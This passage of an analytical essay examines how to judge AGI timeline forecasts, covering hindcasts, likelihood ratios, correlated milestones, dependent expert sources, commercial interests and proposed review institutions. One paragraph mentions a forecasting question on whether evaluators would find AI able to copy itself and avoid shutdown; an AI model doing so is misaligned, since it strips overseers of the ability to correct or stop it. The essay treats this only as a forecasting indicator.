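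A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple extrapolation of past progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a single scale, on which the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. This forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend, so it would miss a slowdown or an acceleration. If an elaborate model of AI research is no more accurate than this extrapolation over the next two years, there is little reason to trust its ten-year forecasts.

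Hindcasts give quicker results, but they may test only part of a forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared four ways of predicting AI models' scores on six benchmarks. It divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted a curve to the oldest group, and used it to predict the next group's scores. It then repeated this with the oldest two groups and then the oldest three.

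| What the prediction used | Typical error (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The model's results on other benchmarks, combined into one number | 0.068 |
| The model's Elo rating, from head-to-head comparisons | 0.080 |
| The computation used to train the model | 0.102 |
| The model's release date | 0.146 |

Using scores on other benchmarks halves the error, but someone forecasting scores for December 2028 would have to forecast those other scores too, and this hindcast leaves that step out. The release date is the only one of the four that she knows in advance.

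The choice of past data also matters. A revised version of METR's time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of 207 days for 2019–2025 but only about three months for models from 2024 alone. Eight doublings would take four and a half years at the first rate and two years at the second. METR's latest estimate is closer to the 2024 figure, which had less data behind it. A forecaster who ran a hindcast today could pick the 2024 period and appear very accurate. The test is fair only if she chooses the period by a rule she could have stated at the time.

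Sensitivity tests have a similar weakness if they change one assumption at a time. Suppose each of three assumptions could move the forecast date by up to three years in either direction. Changing only one never moves the date by more than three years, but if all three are wrong in ways that push the date in the same direction, the forecast could be off by nine years.

### Milestones that separate short timelines from long ones

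A milestone that both sides expected can't show whose timeline is better. How strongly a milestone favors one timeline over the other depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave the milestone divided by the probability the other side gave it.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could defend and looked for differences between them that the public might notice. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

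| Development | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scores in mathematics and coding | Yes | Yes |
| Good work on tasks with no clear right answer | Little progress | Yes |
| Agents that pursue goals reliably for hours or longer in open settings | Mostly poor results | Widespread use |
| AI that keeps learning on the job | Waits for a rare breakthrough | Probably |
| AI's effect on the speed of AI researchers | About twofold | Much larger and growing |
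| Spending on data centres | May fall back for a time | Keeps growing fast |

Mathematics scores barely differ between the two paths, which fits Epoch's finding that people with short and long timelines predicted benchmarks about equally well. The other rows are more informative, but by late 2026 the evidence on them was mixed. On the slow path, AI would struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours. METR's 27-hour horizon contradicts this, at least for tasks with checkable answers, but AI was still poor at METR's tasks that called for judgement. Cotra estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. If she is right, that rules out the slow path as Newman described it.

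Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. It adds that AI companies' revenue may be an exception, because it grew faster than either group seemed to expect. To settle the argument, forecasters should therefore make more predictions about what AI does at work.

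A systematic search for decisive milestones had modest results. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities mattered even less.

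The study was about risk, and questions about AGI dates might divide people more clearly. The small average also includes some large possible changes. In one of the institute's examples, a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance. The sceptic sees a one in five chance of a result that would more than triple that estimate, to 3.4%, and would otherwise lower it to 0.4%.

### How much one result should count

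Suppose Ana gave a milestone a 20% chance and Ben gave it 4%. If it happens, the evidence favours Ana by 20 to 4, or 5 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be 83% (5/6) confident that Ana's view is better. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours Ben, but only by 96 to 80, or 1.2 to 1.

Now suppose that nobody can observe the milestone directly, and that a report of whether it happened is right 80% of the time, whether or not it did. Ana would then put the chance of a report that it happened at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and Ben would put it at 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.224. The ratio of Ana's probability to Ben's falls from 5 to about 1.4.

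| How often the report is right | Ratio in Ana's favour | Confidence in Ana, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 83% |
| 95% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% |

The ratio falls so fast because Ben thinks the milestone is unlikely and would therefore expect most reports of it to be false alarms (0.192 out of 0.224). This is why false alarms lower the ratio more than missed events do. If a reporter misses one real event in five but raises a false alarm only 2% of the time, the ratio is still 3.4.

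METR's November estimate was a surprise of this kind, since that much acceleration had less than a 4% chance under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. How far the estimate should shift trust from some forecasters to others depends heavily on how often such an assessment would indicate a large acceleration when there was none, and nobody has a record from which to calculate that rate.

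### Several milestones, one cause

If three unrelated milestones each favour Ana by 5 to 1, together they favour her by 125 to 1. But AI milestones are usually related. Epoch AI notes that scores on the AI Digest survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

Suppose each of several milestones has a 90% chance of being reached if a new training method works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Ana gives the method a 20% chance of working, and Ben gives it 4%.

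| Milestones reached | Ratio if one wrongly treats them as unrelated | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 5.0 |

The second milestone makes it much clearer that the method worked, but the third adds almost nothing. The ratio can't exceed 5 however many more follow, because Ana and Ben disagree only about whether the method would work. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how strongly its questions are related, so it can't say how much a combination of answers should change people's views.

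### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between forecasts has the same weakness. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that several sources with related errors are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n estimates have equally large errors and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

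| Correlation between errors | Three methods are worth | Ten methods are worth | Limit for any number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue separately gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and he took the match as some reason for more confidence.

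The agreement between the three methods shows that his beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue fit together. If the methods had given 2027, 2031 and 2040, at least two of them would have been badly wrong. But the agreement is much weaker evidence that his beliefs are true, because the same person, with the same general picture of AI progress, chose the growth rates and thresholds for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share a model of how computing power and algorithms improve, so a mistake there would shift all three dates together.

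The November forecasts have the same problem. Lifland and colleagues listed several methods that mostly pointed to 2027, but one of them, which extrapolates the growth of AI's research taste, is a simplified version of their main model. METR's report was also the biggest influence on their forecasts.

For such forecasts to be more independent, different people would have to choose the inputs, use different data and commit to their answers before seeing anyone else's. An economist might work from the tasks that firms have handed over to AI, while an engineer studies why agents fail on long projects. Both could still be wrong about a war that cuts off the chip supply, but their forecasts would share far fewer mistakes than three calculations by one person.

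Forecasters also learn from each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines how to combine forecasts from experts who share information. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, or odds of 1 to 9. Two forecasters started from the same 10%, but each now gives 40% because their evidence raised the odds sixfold, to 6 to 9.

| Where the forecasters' evidence came from | Multiply the outsider's odds by | Outsider's new probability |
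|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate sources | 6 × 6 = 36 | 80% |
| A shared report worth 3, plus separate evidence worth 2 each | 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 57% |
| The same report and nothing else | 6 | 40% |

The forecasters publish 40% in every row, so the outsider can't choose between 40% and 80% without knowing their sources. Those sources are even harder to identify when forecasters defer to one another. For example, Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly because colleagues such as Lifland thought growth was slower, so averaging the two men's dates counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

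Deferring to other forecasters can still be sensible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this was probably because people expected their peers to have learned something. But if everyone reasons this way, one report can change a whole community's forecasts, and the size of the change will make it look as though there is a lot of evidence behind it. Forecasters could reduce this confusion by publishing their forecasts from both before and after they took other people's views into account.

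### Interests and private evidence

AI companies' commercial interest in predicting AGI soon makes their forecasts less informative, though not necessarily false. Suppose an executive would publicly predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if he believed it, and 70% of the time if he didn't. His prediction should then raise the odds that he believes it by a factor of only 9/7, or about 1.3.

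Companies' spending is more convincing than their statements, because they lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues rate investment as a highly robust signal of what the industry believes, though they add that markets can be irrational. But data centres can also be profitable if AI becomes a very useful product that falls well short of AGI. The spending is therefore good evidence that computing power will grow, but weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

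Lifland and colleagues have an interest too, since they used their November forecast to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI. They may be right, but their advocacy is a good reason for people who don't share their position to check the model.

Commercial interests can also affect the data. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its results for o3. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the model it released.

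The most useful evidence may never become public. Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would see it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and asks that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

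Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they aren't seeing. They also have some evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR wrote that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion.

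A second evaluator with the same access could make the finding more credible by reaching its own conclusion before seeing METR's. Anthropic could also deposit the redacted evidence with a third party and release it in two years, when it would be less useful to competitors. Even with no new facts about AI, raising the report's reliability from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the strength of the evidence in the case of Ana and Ben.

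### Institutions that don't exist yet

Weather forecasting has competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting has only a few independent models, and that nobody systematically reproduces the models' results, looks for coding errors or tests other assumptions. A volunteer, titotal, chose to check the *AI 2027* code and found the error in it.

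A report for RAND recommends paying independent teams to rebuild the influential models, develop rivals with different structures and search for circumstances in which a forecast would fail. A shared record of the models' assumptions would make it easier to see why their dates differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* already collects dated forecasts every month, which provides part of the forecasting tournament the report proposes, but there is still no routine adversarial review.

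They also want AI companies to develop standard measures of the share of their research that AI does, in a form they could later share with governments or trusted evaluators. Companies have little reason to go first, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest an industry-wide agreement, perhaps with a government's help.

RAND's report argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but it discloses that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted it. These language models come from three of the companies whose progress the report assesses. The case for replication is sound whoever drafted it, but the report's ratings of evidence deserve more caution. It gives the shift towards earlier AGI dates its highest rating for robustness because several "independent methods" agree,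 yet it warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and may make the same errors. The warning is more convincing, since surveys, prediction markets and models all responded to the same advances in AI.

### Comparing four kinds of forecast

The table applies the five tests for a quantitative forecast to the main sources of AGI dates.

| Test | Surveys of researchers | Base rates | Brain-computation models | Trend models |
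|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear target? | Precise wording, but similar targets get dates 69 years apart | Yes, though the result hardly depends on it | Mostly: economic growth ten times faster | Clear for the trend, disputed for AGI |
| Comparable cases resolved? | Only for nearer milestones | Yes, but people dispute which cases are comparable | None for the amount of computation needed | Many for the trend, none for the threshold |
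| Form fixed before testing? | Questions yes, method of combining answers no | No: Davidson adjusted some inputs to get plausible results | Yes: Cotra published hers in 2020 | Partly: modellers often revise them |
| Error measured? | Only for nearer milestones | No | For the inputs, and the one for algorithms was far too low | Over months or a few years |
| Survives other assumptions? | No: the median runs from about 2040 to beyond 2110 | Partly: 1–18% by 2036 | No: the date can move by decades | No: the curve and threshold can move it by years |

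Cotra's model does better here than its reputation might suggest, because other people could find its mistake about algorithms and measure the effect. Trend models have the best evidence for the next year or two, but not for the AGI threshold.

### Claims that need less support

No column in that table justifies much confidence in a full distribution, but some narrower claims need less evidence.

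A forecaster can justify a claim about direction without justifying a full timeline distribution. To say that a result makes early AGI more likely, she only has to show that the result was more probable if AGI is near than if it is far off, not how much more probable. Similarly, a survey with a constant bias can still show that researchers' opinions have moved.

A wider probability range is easier to defend, because the evidence only has to rule out values outside it, but it is also less useful. For example, someone may be able to defend putting the chance of AGI by 2035 between 10% and 50% without having any reason to prefer 20% to 40%.

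A lower bound on a probability can rest on a single plausible model. Suppose a trend model deserves at least a quarter of the weight and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40%. The overall chance is then at least 10%, even if every other model puts it at zero. The same reasoning works for late dates, so a person can consistently hold that AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 and at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2060. Showing that the chance of AGI by 2030 is below 1% is much harder, because it means ruling out every fast route, including any that nobody has thought of.

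Some decisions require only a lower bound, as did that of the ministry that could spend £10 million to prevent £400 million of damage.
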